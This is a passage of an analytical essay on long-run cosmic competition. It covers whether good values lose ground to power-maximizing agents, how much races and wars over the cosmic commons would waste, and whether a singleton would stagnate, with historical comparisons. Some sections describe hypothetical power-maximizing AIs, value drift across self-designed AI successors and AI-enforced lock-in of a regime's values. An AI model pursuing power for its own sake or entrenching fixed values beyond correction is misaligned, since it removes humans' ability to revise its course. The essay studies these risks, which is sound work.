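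### What a small gap in growth costs

If good values do slow growth, the damage depends on how long the growth lasts. Suppose two groups grow exponentially and the group with good values grows more slowly by a rate d. If R is its size divided by its rival's, then after t years:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−dt)

If a power that reinvests everything grows at 5% a year, one that diverts a fiftieth of that investment to art might grow at 4.9%. With that gap of 0.1 percentage points a year, the second power's size relative to the first would fall by a factor of about 2.7 after a thousand years and about 22,000 after ten thousand. The table gives the second power's share of the total if the two start out equal.

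| Yearly gap in growth | Share after 1,000 years | Share after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 47.5% | 27% |
| 0.1 points | 27% | 0.0045% |
| 1 point | 0.0045% | Practically nothing |

Making the gap ten times smaller has the same effect as making the growth phase ten times shorter. The loss stops when growth stops, provided each group can hold what it has. If both groups run out of new resources after a thousand years, a group with 27% at that point keeps 27%. If holdings aren't secure, the larger group can take the rest.

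Nobody knows how many years the growth would take, so it is easier to count doublings. If a group's growth rate is lower than its rival's by a fraction ε, then after the rival has doubled N times, the group's size relative to the rival has fallen to 2^(−εN) of its starting value. Growing from one star to 10²² takes about 73 doublings. Over that span, a group growing 0.1% slower than its rival would lose about 5% of its relative size, and one growing 1% slower would lose about 40%. At 10% slower, it would keep less than a hundredth. These figures assume exponential growth throughout, which the limited speed of travel would eventually prevent.

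A group that follows Christiano's reasoning would nearly close the gap with power-maximizers by putting off its art until the growth phase ends. If value is linear in resources, the delay is well worth it, since nearly all the resources come later. But everyone alive during the growth phase would have to live without the art, and Assadi doubts that people can be relied on to give up present consumption for such distant benefits.

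### Strategies that good agents can't copy

Carlsmith lists several reasons why copying a rival might fail even for an agent with unlimited patience. One is that good agents may refuse to lie, steal or kill, while the paperclip-maker will do all three whenever it helps. Honesty helps in repeated dealings, so this refusal is the biggest disadvantage when a single betrayal is enough to take power for good. Crawford thinks people with good values may reason better and compromise more readily, but fanatics are quicker to seize power ruthlessly and silence their critics. He doesn't think anyone can be confident about which side's advantages are larger.

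The winning strategy may also itself be harmful. If the most productive economy depended on suffering workers or a tyrannical state, a good agent that copied it would be creating what it wanted to prevent. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith points out that a century is a small sample from which to judge all possible political systems. Agents who never ask whether their methods cause suffering would also have an advantage, even if the answer would horrify them.

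Some good agents will have vulnerable people to protect. A power that cares about biological humans has to keep them fed and safe from attack, while a rival that doesn't care about them can put all its resources into machines. This burden is heaviest early on. Once a civilization has a million star systems, looking after one inhabited planet takes a tiny share of its resources, although an enemy might still threaten the planet to extract concessions.

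### The price of keeping the same values

Preventing value drift could be a more lasting drain on resources. Copying a mind exactly may take few resources, but a growing civilization also has to design better minds and check that each new one shares its makers' values. Assadi notes that if advanced AIs resemble larger versions of today's neural networks, they may understand how they work little better than people understand their own brains.

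Suppose a careful lineage takes 101 years to double because it spends one year checking for value drift, while a careless one takes 100. By the time the careless lineage has doubled 73 times, the careful one is about 60% of its size. Without the checks, the careful lineage would grow just as fast, but if 1% of its members permanently lost their original values at each doubling, only about 48% would still hold them after 73 doublings. So the checks are worth the delay to a lineage that cares about its values. A lineage that is happy for any successor to have power doesn't need the checks, because it doesn't mind drift.

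Competition could therefore favour an intermediate amount of drift. A lineage whose values change completely every generation passes none of them on, while one that refuses every design it can't fully verify may expand too slowly. This weakens the case for strategy-stealing, which requires agents to keep the same distant goal even as they change enormously. It also makes the paperclip-maker somewhat less worrying, because an AI with a rigid and arbitrary goal would be slowed by the same need to verify new designs.

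### Ideas that spread faster

Values also spread by persuasion, and some may be more persuasive for reasons unrelated to their merit. Crawford uses the replicator equation to show how this could change the outcome. In the favourable version, people who care about the far future and have good values begin as 1% of the population and spread 50% faster than everyone else. If the model's unit of time is a year, they reach 60% in ten years.

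Crawford then adds a fanatical group that begins at 0.2% of the population and spreads 20% faster than the people with good values. The people with good values now peak at just over 20%, when the fanatics already make up about half, and then decline. He chose these rates for illustration and thinks it implausible that one group would always spread faster. But the model shows that people with good values can outgrow those who are indifferent to the future and still lose ground to a faster rival.

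Fanatical movements have often spread quickly in times of fear, when people are drawn to a simple message and a strong group identity. A movement with good values could copy some of their methods, such as telling better stories. But if its values include letting people think for themselves, it could not copy their propaganda without giving up that value.

### Rivals who want growth itself

Carlsmith worries most about power-maximizers. A paperclip-maker that reaches a new galaxy wants to save most of it for paperclips, but a power-maximizer might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent with good values can do the same for a while, but if it does so everywhere, it will have nothing left to use well. It could agree with the paperclip-maker that both should slow down and waste less, but it couldn't make that deal with the power-maximizer.

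Carlsmith admits that he is choosing the opponent to suit the problem. Good values probably couldn't match every possible rival, but they only need to match the rivals that actually appear. Some rivals with bad values might also be handicapped, for example by strict moral rules of their own or by having fragile people to protect.

Whether power-maximizers appear at all depends partly on who selects AIs. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs, because buyers do the selecting and may want docile, obedient ones. It accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* argues that the ruthless would probably win a competition among intelligent agents drawn at random from all possible designs. But developers will probably try only a tiny fraction of those designs, because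 training is expensive and new models build on old ones.

Both arguments are stronger for the coming decades than for the following million years, when many more designs will have had a chance to compete. Power-maximizers can also develop gradually, as ordinary companies and states come to value growth for its own sake.

### What a world of power-maximizers might contain

How much it matters if good values lose also depends on what replaces them. Suppose a galaxy governed by good values is worth 1. If power-maximizers took it and made it worth 0.3, the loss would be 0.7, but if they filled it with suffering and made it worth −0.5, the loss would be 1.5.

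Carlsmith doubts the bleakest common picture, in which a mindless replicator spreads everywhere, because power-maximizers would have to solve new problems and fight intelligent enemies as well as build starships. An audience member suggested that a superintelligence might release a simple blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed that this could happen, but he expects smarter competitors to have the advantage eventually.

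If power-maximizers were intelligent, their world would contain a lot of knowledge, and they would keep learning. It might contain consciousness, if any mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious to some degree, but nobody knows whether that is true. Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure, which might not accompany getting what one wants. He also doubts that efficiency guarantees beauty, and says that missiles "aren't actually that beautiful". Allies might cooperate closely without being kind to anyone weaker, and there would still be wars. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a world much as they feel about nature today, in which some see mostly splendour and others mostly suffering.

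His general reason for pessimism is that two things that usually occur together tend to separate under strong pressure for only one of them. Millidge's account of how competition produced human drives offers some hope that power and goodness are more closely connected than that suggests. But a commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the written version of Millidge's talk, worried that it was misleading to call such drives "human values" in the relevant sense. Selection might produce curiosity in every successful mind without producing any concern for others.

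### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether those who reach resources first can easily defend them. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought this about 80% likely, and therefore estimated that doing nothing about power-maximizers would lose about 20% of the future's value. But easy defence protects only what good agents have already claimed, so the estimate also depends on whether they grow fast enough, relative to power-maximizers, to claim their share.

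Researchers could start to measure part of that gap by having teams of AI agents design their own successors over many generations. Some teams would check that each successor kept its goals, while others could skip the checks. The difference in speed would give a rough value for ε. If checking slowed growth by 0.1%, strategy-stealing would still work almost fully after 73 doublings, but at 10% it would fail badly. Early results might overstate or understate ε, since better tools could make checking easier and stranger designs could make it harder.

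It would also help to know whether agents that postpone what they value later pursue it. Charitable foundations are a rough human comparison, because a founder's aims have to survive generations of new staff with aims of their own. For AIs, researchers could give agents a goal that they can pursue only after a long period of competition, and see how many pursue it when the competition ends.

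## How much races and conflict would waste

Even if good values kept their full share of power, the future could lose much of its worth, because rivals may use up the cosmic commons, the reachable stars and galaxies that nobody yet owns, in competing for it. A singleton could settle these stars and galaxies without a race. Estimates of how much independent powers would lose range from under 1% to nearly everything. They vary mainly because of different assumptions about how far a ship can travel in one voyage and whether owners can defend what they reach.

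### Tullock's contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a simple contest in which n rivals spend resources to win a prize worth V. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as in a lottery where everyone can buy as many tickets as they like. Losers don't get their money back. If one rival spends x and everyone together spends X, that rival's expected gain is:

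(x / X) × V − x

Each rival keeps spending until one more unit raises its expected prize by only one unit. When the rivals are identical, each stops at V(n − 1)/n², so together they spend:

Total spending = V × (n − 1)/n

Two rivals therefore waste half of the prize between them, and ten waste 90%. Each of the ten spends 9% of V for a one-in-ten chance of winning, so its average gain is only 1% of V. If all ten had agreed to spend almost nothing, each would have had the same chance of winning, and almost none of the prize would have been wasted.

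The formula assumes that the rivals are equally strong, value the prize equally, care only about their average gain, choose at the same time and can't make a binding agreement. It also assumes that the spending has no other use. If an arms race produced useful inventions, some of the money would not be wasted.

The waste also depends on how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. In a more general version of the model, each rival's chance depends on its spending raised to a power r, and Tullock's lottery is the case where r is 1. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the payoffs for other values. If r is 0.1, extra spending hardly changes the odds, and two rivals waste only 5% of the prize. If r is 2 or more, they waste all of it. In a race to a star, r might be very high, if a slightly faster ship wins everything, or very low, if all the ships are already near a speed limit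 and luck decides.

People tend to spend even more than the theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 laboratory studies of the lottery version. In the median study, spending was 72% above the prediction. At that rate, two rivals would together spend 86% of the prize's value. Some participants made mistakes, and others seemed to enjoy winning. In one experiment, more than 40% paid to compete for a prize of zero. Advanced AIs might make fewer mistakes, but power-maximizers could resemble the participants who spent money just to win.

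Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that total spending, and so waste, also falls when rivals are unequal, because the weaker ones hold back, and when luck matters more than effort. Long contests are more worrying. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals who fight a series of battles for one prize always waste less than the prize is worth, but its upper limit on the waste approaches 100% of the prize's value as the minimum number of battles grows.

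### When the prize is larger than the rivals' means

Tullock's model puts no limit on what rivals can spend, but powers competing for galaxies can burn only resources they have already reached. A commenter in the online discussion *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* imagines two powers that each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to how much of its own resources it burns. As Tullock's formula predicts, each burns a quarter of a galaxy. Together they lose half of the first galaxy, which is a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources.

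Now suppose the same two powers compete for 100 galaxies. Each would like to burn 25 galaxies in the race but owns only half of one. They burn everything they have, and the loss is one galaxy out of 101, or about 1%. A single race, however fierce, can't waste much of a large prize if it starts from a small base. The loss becomes large only if the winners of each region keep burning it to compete for the next one.

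### Hanson's burning frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models this kind of repeated race. Colonists send out ships, which Hanson calls seeds, to "oases" such as stars. A seed that arrives safely uses local resources to build a colony, which later launches more seeds. Nobody enforces claims to empty oases, so whoever arrives first keeps each one. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that the colonists have varied aims, and that settlement has continued for many generations.

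Let G be the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to found new colonies. If G is above 1, some colonists can launch a little earlier or send their seeds a little farther and still replace themselves. They pull ahead of everyone else and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1, so the colonists who remain at the frontier are those who maximize:

Speed of advance = distance per generation / time per generation, with G = 1

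A frontier colony might turn everything it can quickly use into a million seeds and lose all but one of them. Colonists who held anything back would fall behind. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) found a related effect in a simulation of civilizations that either look after their planets or exploit them like parasites. The parasites did better when colonization was faster.

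However, the frontier doesn't destroy everything. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning tree trunks, because colonists in a hurry ignore resources that take a long time to extract. The frontier would destroy roughly the share of resources that can be used quickly, whether that is a tenth of the total or nine-tenths. Colonies could also leave a few settlers behind to develop what was left and defend it against later arrivals, with very little effect on the frontier's speed. Selection at the frontier would only weakly influence whether these settlers stayed or what they valued.

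Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. One of the most important assumptions is that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in a single voyage. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away. If seeds have to stop often on the way, selection has many generations to favour the colonists who burn the most resources.

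### What speed costs

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers ships that can travel much farther without stopping. Suppose a civilization turns a fraction f of a stock of mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses. The probes then travel at:

v = c × √(1 − f²)

If half of the mass becomes probes, they travel at 0.87c, where c is the speed of light. If only a tenth becomes probes, they travel at 0.995c, so the civilization gives up four-fifths of its probes to go 15% faster. Cutting the fraction further, from a tenth to a hundredth, gives up nine-tenths of the remaining probes for half a percent more speed. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the first change would save about 150 million years on a journey of a billion light-years, and the second would save about 5 million.

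Braking further increases the resources needed for high speed. With a perfect rocket, a probe that has to stop itself needs a launch mass of about 3.7 times its payload at 0.87c and about 20 times its payload at 0.995c. Counting both effects, the faster probes deliver about one twenty-seventh as much payload from the same stock of resources. Collisions with dust and gas also limit speed, so beyond some point extra resources allow more probes but not faster ones.

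These limits lessen the concern about waste. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could supply and launch millions of kilograms of probes towards each of 10²² stars at about 96% of the speed of light. He concludes that a fast expansion would use only a tiny share of the resources it reached. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes a similar view in the online discussion of strategy-stealing but is not very confident of it.

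Sandberg allows for two exceptions. A civilization might need enormous numbers of probes if most of them fail on the way. Rivals whose probes have all reached the speed limit might also launch extra ones to improve their odds of winning, as in Tullock's contest. But if the rivals all start from one solar system, their first race can use up only what that system contains.

Unequal rivals may have less reason to race. If two groups start at the same time and each knows what the other has, the richer one can send the same probes to the same places faster and arrive first everywhere. The richer group might therefore offer a small guaranteed share to avoid using up resources in a race, and the poorer group might accept it. But the poorer group could instead launch early in secret, or concentrate on a few targets and hope that its rival doesn't notice.

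A slower group can also win by settling nearby stars first. In Sandberg's example, one group goes straight to a star 200 light-years away at 0.83c and arrives in 240 years. Another group can reach only 0.55c at the start, so the direct journey would take it about 360 years. Instead, it collects resources from nearby stars, uses them to launch faster probes, and arrives after 214 years in total. The first group could have done the same but made the mistake of leaving the nearby stars to its rival.

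Using resources too early may waste more than speed does. Sandberg cites an earlier paper in which he and two colleagues estimated that computers could do up to 10³⁰ times as much with the same energy once the universe had cooled. On a linear view, owners who used everything early because they feared losing it would waste practically all of its value. In 2019 Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed the estimate, arguing that computers can already dispose of their waste entropy efficiently in other ways, so waiting for a colder universe brings no such gain. If they are right, impatience would waste much less.

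### Racing first and building later

In a 2012 reply to Hanson on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman argued that a good civilization could race first and turn to welfare afterwards. He compared two rival civilizations, one that wants to fill the universe with rich, happy lives and one that only wants to expand as fast as possible.

A probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a library of technology. Shulman suggests that instructions about what to do after the race might add one part in a billion to this information. Since the information would be a small part of the probe's mass, the extra instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind a rival without them. Differences in the spacing of stars or the number of meteorite impacts would matter much more.

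Selection has only a limited time to act on this handicap, because the expansion of the universe limits settlers to galaxies within a few billion light-years. With endless unclaimed stars, even a handicap this small would eventually decide the race. The reward for burning resources also shrinks as space fills up. A civilization that wanted good lives would have no reason to burn the last stars it reached, and it could stop most of the waste well before reaching them.

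In a comment under the post, Hanson agreed that this could work for a patient enough civilization, but warned that it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control." Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with so much patience. That answer is good if engineers can keep a probe's goals fixed for billions of years, but weaker if the probes have to redesign themselves on the way.

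Shulman's argument shows how good values could keep their share of the universe, but not that the share would still be intact. During the race, both civilizations would burn any resources that made them noticeably faster. In his example, an even split with no waste could be half as good as a universe belonging entirely to the better civilization. If each side burned half of its share during the race, the split would be only a quarter as good as that universe.

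### Attack and defence in space

After the race, losses depend on whether owners can keep what they have claimed. In a 2026 talk, Wiblin presented Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by a civilization with the best possible technology. The analysis compares three kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | What helps the attacker | What helps the defender |
|---|---|---|
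| Lasers powered by a galaxy's stars | They arrive without warning and could destroy a planet like Earth in a fraction of a second | The attacker aims with information millions of years old, so moving targets escape |
| Projectiles close to the speed of light | They can steer towards a target as they approach | Defenders may have up to a quarter of a million years' warning, and a small push makes a projectile miss |
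| Invasion fleets | They could seize territory | They must brake in full view and fight millions of light-years from home |

Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) includes Millidge's explanation that invasion is so inefficient because a fleet has to carry its own braking fuel. Installations at home can push the fleet up to speed, but it can't count on having any at its destination to slow it down. Accelerating the braking fuel also takes more energy.

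A prepared defender would remove the hydrogen from its stars and spread its population among billions of moving habitats. Wiblin concludes that conquerors would usually lose more than they gained, that wars would waste few of the universe's resources in the long run, and that whoever settled a galaxy first would probably keep it. Hanson likewise assumes in his model that invading a developed oasis is unprofitable.

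However, most of the defender's advantages come from distance, and powers that share one solar system are much closer together. Their planets follow predictable orbits, and attackers can aim with information that is only minutes or hours old. Attack may therefore be strongest early on, before anyone has settled other stars, when a war could decide who settles the rest of the universe.

Destroying a colony may also be easier than capturing it. Hanson suggests that long-range weapons might be able to destroy an oasis using relatively few resources, even where an invasion would use up more than it captured. An attacker that only wanted resources would gain little from this, but one that hated its neighbours' way of life might think it worthwhile.

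Another reason Sandberg assumes claims would be secure is that an owner about to lose a star system could destroy its resources first. Suppose an invasion uses up 10 units of resources and the system is worth 100. If the owner can burn 95 units before losing control, the invader ends up 5 units worse off than if it had not invaded. This "scorched earth" threat wastes almost nothing while everyone believes it. If an attack comes anyway, nearly the whole system is lost, and an attacker who wanted to destroy it has succeeded.

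Peace would still require some defences. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that states spent about 2.5% of world output on their armed forces in 2024. If independent powers spent the same share forever, they would lose about 2.5% of the future's value on a linear view. A tense peace could waste much more. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that an arms race drastically reduces how efficiently a civilization uses its resources. Mobile habitats would also use energy somewhat less efficiently than fixed collectors around stars. Shulman accepted that the need for defence might interfere with plans to use a star's energy slowly over trillions of years.

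### What a singleton would spend instead

A singleton could prevent races among its own members, but it would have to police them. If inspections took 1% of every star system's resources, that share would be lost for as long as they continued. Policing could take more resources than defence if it meant inspecting every mind, or fewer if nearly all colonists shared the singleton's aims and the checks were automatic.

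A singleton would have to establish control before rule-breakers got too far away. Hanson points out that while the economy near Earth is growing quickly, later and richer fleets can overtake anyone who leaves without permission, but they can't once growth and innovation slow. This gives a singleton a reason to delay all settlement until its checks work.

Delaying space settlement loses little if nobody else is competing. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. At that rate, waiting a million years would lose only 0.02% of them. Waiting could lose more if there are alien rivals. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) presents a model in which civilizations that expand at high speed tend to dominate the universe even if they are rare.

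Creating the singleton could waste the most value. Suppose one power tries to conquer the others, and the war has a 10% chance of causing extinction. The attempt loses 10% of the future's expected value, four times as much as a permanent defence budget of 2.5%. Rivals who expected such an attempt might also race to make their own first. They would use few resources compared with the cosmic commons, but they might neglect safety in the rush to build weapons or AIs.

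Powers could avoid the war by agreeing to form a singleton. But if they can make and enforce an agreement that strong, they might be able to divide space between them and remain independent. Carlsmith counts burning the cosmic commons among the problems such coordination could solve, unless power-maximizers are involved.

### From almost nothing to almost everything

The estimates differ so much because they describe different kinds of race.

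| What the estimate assumes | Share of resources lost |
|---|---|
| One long-range race from a single solar system, with secure claims and very cheap defence | Under 1% |
| The same race, followed by permanent defence spending at today's rate | About 3% |
| Two equal powers that burn part of one galaxy to win another | 25% |
| Many short hops, no enforced claims, and resources that colonists can use quickly | Nearly everything |

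Sandberg's calculations make the low end more likely than the high end, because a few long voyages would give selection little time to favour colonists who burn everything. But the calculations depend on probes that can cross millions of light-years and then rebuild an industry. If there is an 80% chance of losing 3% and a 20% chance of losing 90%, the expected loss is about 20%. Nearly all of that comes from the bad case, so the expected loss depends much more on whether the bad case has a 20% or a 2% chance than on whether the good case loses 1% or 3%.

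On these numbers, a singleton that formed peacefully and spent 1% on policing would save most of the 20%. One formed through a war with a 10% risk of extinction would save only about half of it. If the bad case had only a 2% chance, independent powers would lose about 5% on average, and the expected loss from the war would exceed what it could save.

Better measurements of dust between the stars would help narrow the range. Sandberg finds that a few sturdy probes are enough to survive the dust below a certain distance, but that the number needed grows exponentially beyond it. Astronomers disagree about how much of the dust consists of larger grains, which are the most dangerous. If those grains are common, settlers may have to travel in short hops, as Hanson assumes. Engineers could also estimate how much of a star system a new colony could use before the frontier had moved too far ahead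 to catch.

Researchers could test the economic assumptions much sooner by having AI agents play Tullock's contest. They could vary the number of agents, the size of the prize relative to each agent's wealth, and whether agents can inspect one another's plans. If agents that could inspect plans regularly agreed to divide the prize, even ten equal powers might waste far less than 90%. If the agents overspent as people do, or paid to win worthless prizes, the higher estimates would be more believable.

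## Whether a single power would stagnate or keep its errors

A singleton could avoid most of the waste of races and wars, but with no rivals it might keep a bad policy forever. Bostrom counts this as a major risk of creating one. The harm would also be wider than when a single state goes bad, because a singleton governs a whole civilization.

### How rivals limit the damage

In a divided world, Bostrom explains, several things limit the harm that a failing state can do:

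- More successful states may overtake it.
- Other states may invade it or intervene.
- Some of its people may emigrate.
- Technologies and discoveries may filter in from abroad.
- Better-run societies may inspire its reformers.

East Germany had most of these protections. About three million people left before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Most of those who stayed could watch West German television, and in 1990 they joined West Germany, which was richer. But the protections don't always work. North Korea has had a far richer neighbour for decades, yet few of its people can leave or learn much about the outside world, and its weapons deter invasion.

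A bad singleton would have none of these protections, because there would be nobody outside it.

### Why a regime's values could last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that new technology could remove most of the causes of past change, so a singleton might last even though every past regime has changed or fallen. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball's path while the wheel is spinning, but the ball always comes to rest.

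One of these causes is death, which a ruler might escape by uploading his mind. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had done this in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Another cause is that children don't simply inherit their parents' values. Rulers who could design the next generation could choose its values, so people living under a dictatorship might sincerely support it and need hardly any policing. Individuals might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and social pressure might push ordinary people to lock in their beliefs in the same way.

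Inventions have upset many regimes, but a civilization that had discovered nearly everything would face few such surprises. Better forecasting would also help its leaders avoid blunders and prepare for natural disasters. The AI-enforced constitution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could use exact copies of the original AI to stop institutions from drifting from their founders' aims.

A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. Suppose a world government can secure itself for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if it had a 5% chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 42% chance of surviving 17 periods, which together last more than a million years. If it instead faced a 5% risk every decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than 1%.

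### Reasons to doubt that they would

The calculation depends on the periods continuing to double. For the risk to stay at 5% in each period, the risk per year has to halve each time, so by the 17th period it would have to be about 65,000 times lower than at the start. This might be possible for a regime that no longer faced surprises, but nobody has experience of machines or institutions anywhere near that reliable. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

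Exact copying also doesn't settle what a regime's values mean in a new situation. MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States constitution. But in 1791, four years after helping to write it, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. Copies of one AI would agree with one another, but they might still have no good answer to a question their makers never imagined, and a long series of judgment calls could take the regime far from its founders' intentions.

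Bostrom expects better surveillance and lie detection to help singletons form and keep power, but he thinks widespread cryptography could make some centralized kinds of singleton harder to establish.

But if MacAskill is right about the technology, a divided world could lose its protections too. Nobody could invade a badly run star system if defence were much easier than attack. No new discoveries would arrive from outside once everyone knew everything useful, and people designed to be loyal wouldn't emigrate. Better societies could still set an example, but it might not sway minds that had made themselves unable to doubt. Rival states could even make a mistake permanent by signing a treaty that AIs would enforce forever. Rivalry may therefore correct errors much better over the next few centuries than over the following million years.

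### Divided Europe and unified China

No singleton has ever existed, so the closest historical evidence comes from comparing regions under one large empire with regions split among many states. Walter Scheidel makes this comparison in *Escape from Rome* (2019), which argues that Europe eventually grew rich because no empire reunited it after Rome fell. Koyama (2021) reviews the argument in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*. China also broke up after its Han dynasty, but the Sui dynasty reunited it in the sixth century. European rulers remained weak and had to bargain with nobles, cities and the Church, and this bargaining produced parliaments and independent towns.

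Scheidel's best illustration is the long sea voyages that China's Ming dynasty launched in the early 15th century. The court spent enormous sums on them, then stopped them when its preferences changed, and China had no other court that could continue them. Columbus, by contrast, could go to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

In *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2017) argues that political division helped European science. He says reverence for ancient wisdom holds back knowledge because it limits what anyone may discover. In Europe this reverence faded between about 1500 and 1700, partly because rulers competed to employ scholars who had made their names with new ideas. In 1666, for example, the kings of France and Poland both offered posts to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany made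 him court mathematician to keep him.

Authors could also get around censors. Mokyr's column for VoxEU describes how publishers in Protestant cities printed books by Galileo that the Church's censors would not allow in Italy. In a passage that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes, Scheidel writes that division helped mainly by preventing conservatives from coordinating to suppress new ideas, and less by driving innovation directly.

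Division alone did not make Europe rich. Mokyr points out that India, the Middle East and Africa were also divided for much of their history without becoming similarly rich. He thinks Europe also benefited from a shared intellectual culture. Scholars wrote in Latin, exchanged letters across borders and could hope for readers all over the continent, which made difficult books worth writing. A singleton could easily provide a shared culture, but it would find it harder to provide places where its censors had no power.

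Division also did a lot of harm. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) finds that wars between settled states were more common in Europe than in China, and that Europeans paid much higher taxes. But China suffered more of the worst wars.

| | China | Western and central Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Political unity | One state ruled for 1,008 of the years from AD 0 to 1800 | 114 states in 1300 |
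| Wars before 1750 that killed over five million people | 5 | 2 |
| Tax per person in 1750, in grams of silver | 11.8 | 58 on average |
| The same tax as a share of a bare subsistence income | 6% | 27% |

Ko and colleagues conclude that unity was better in peacetime, because it avoided wasteful competition, but left China more exposed to disaster, because the whole country suffered when an empire collapsed. By very rough estimates, China lost about a third of its population during the Mongol invasions, while Europe had only one comparable loss after the fall of Rome, during the Black Death. The researchers suggest that these disasters repeatedly interrupted China's technical progress, because so much knowledge existed only in people's heads.

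### What the history can and can't show

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of unity. In Ko and colleagues' model, the threat from nomads on the northern steppe pushed China towards unity, and nomads also took part in its worst wars. Some of the damage that seems to result from unity may therefore have come from living next to the steppe. Similarly, whatever kept Europe divided may have helped it in other ways, and historians disagree about what it was. Scheidel attributes much of the division to geography, but Turchin (2020), in *Review of Escape from Rome*, objects that seas can also connect regions, as the Mediterranean did for Rome.

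The answer also depends on the date of the comparison. China was the most economically developed region in the world for much of the past two thousand years, and someone comparing it with Europe in 1300 would probably have concluded that unity was better. Koyama finds Scheidel's emphasis on division fairly persuasive, but says nobody yet knows "how much it mattered". He also cites the historian Tonio Andrade, who argues that China itself was often divided and at war before 1683, so the contrast with Europe is smaller than it looks.

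Andrade's point allows a better test, because periods of unity and division within China share the same geography. According to the University of Oxford's summary of his book, the economist Yasheng Huang used new databases of Chinese inventions and found that China was most inventive, but less stable, when it was politically and ideologically mixed. In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, he calls the divided centuries between the Han and Sui dynasties China's "European moment", with more freedom of thought, more war and frequent changes of government. This supports Scheidel, although war and new ideas may both have followed from the collapse of the old order.

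An AI singleton could be less prone to stagnation than an empire in some ways and more prone in others. Emperors died, fought over the succession and relied on officials who hid bad news. A machine could avoid these problems, and a civilization that stored its knowledge in many places would not lose it in a disaster. But even unified China had neighbours to trade with, learn from and fear. A singleton would have none, so the history of empires may understate how far it could stagnate. Mokyr and Scheidel argue that new ideas are safer when the people who want to suppress them don't control everywhere, and this seems likely to hold for both empires and a singleton.

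### Knowledge, culture and morals

Whether a singleton would stagnate depends partly on the kind of progress. A singleton with fixed aims has good reason to keep learning about the world, because better science helps it achieve almost any aim. The main exception is knowledge that threatens the regime, such as research into how its citizens' loyalty works. A singleton also does not need rivals to reveal its scientific mistakes, since a bridge built on bad physics falls down. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might use evolutionary methods to increase its internal diversity if that served its goals.

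Culture could also stay lively under fixed laws, because a singleton would not need to control music, cooking or most customs. The singleton might still cause stagnation by accident. If nobody died and few people were born, the same minds could dominate every art for a very long time. Hanson's worry about values that no longer suit their circumstances would apply mainly to customs that the singleton enforced.

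Moral errors are the hardest to correct, because a society can mistreat a group that can't resist without any practical failure to reveal the mistake. A regime that has fixed its aims also, by definition, doesn't want to change them. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may happen the way the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did, with new ideas winning because the older generation dies and a new one grows up without its prejudices. If so, a society that designed its children to share its values would lose its main source of moral progress, however many rulers it had.

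Rivalry also has a poor record of correcting moral errors. Mokyr notes that constant war with each other gave European states better weapons, and that their superior technology helped them conquer other peoples and ship enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. The competition that corrected errors in astronomy also greatly expanded the slave trade. A dominant power sometimes helped to correct this error. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, its navy, then the strongest in the world, spent decades stopping slave ships, including those of other countries.

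### What a chance to revise is worth

Suppose the founders of a singleton have a 60% chance of choosing good values, which lead to a future worth 0.5, and a 40% chance of choosing bad ones, which lead to a future worth 0.1. If their choice is permanent, the expected value is 0.34.

Now suppose they hold a review every century. If the current values are bad, the review has a 50% chance of replacing them with good ones. If the current values are good, it has a 5% chance of replacing them with bad ones. After one review the chance of having good values rises from 60% to 77%, and after two it is about 85%. In general, if c is the chance of correcting bad values and q is the chance of spoiling good ones, repeated reviews lead to:

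Long-run chance of having good values = c / (c + q)

Here that is about 91%, wherever the founders started. The first few centuries hardly matter in a very long future, so the expected value is about 0.46 instead of 0.34.

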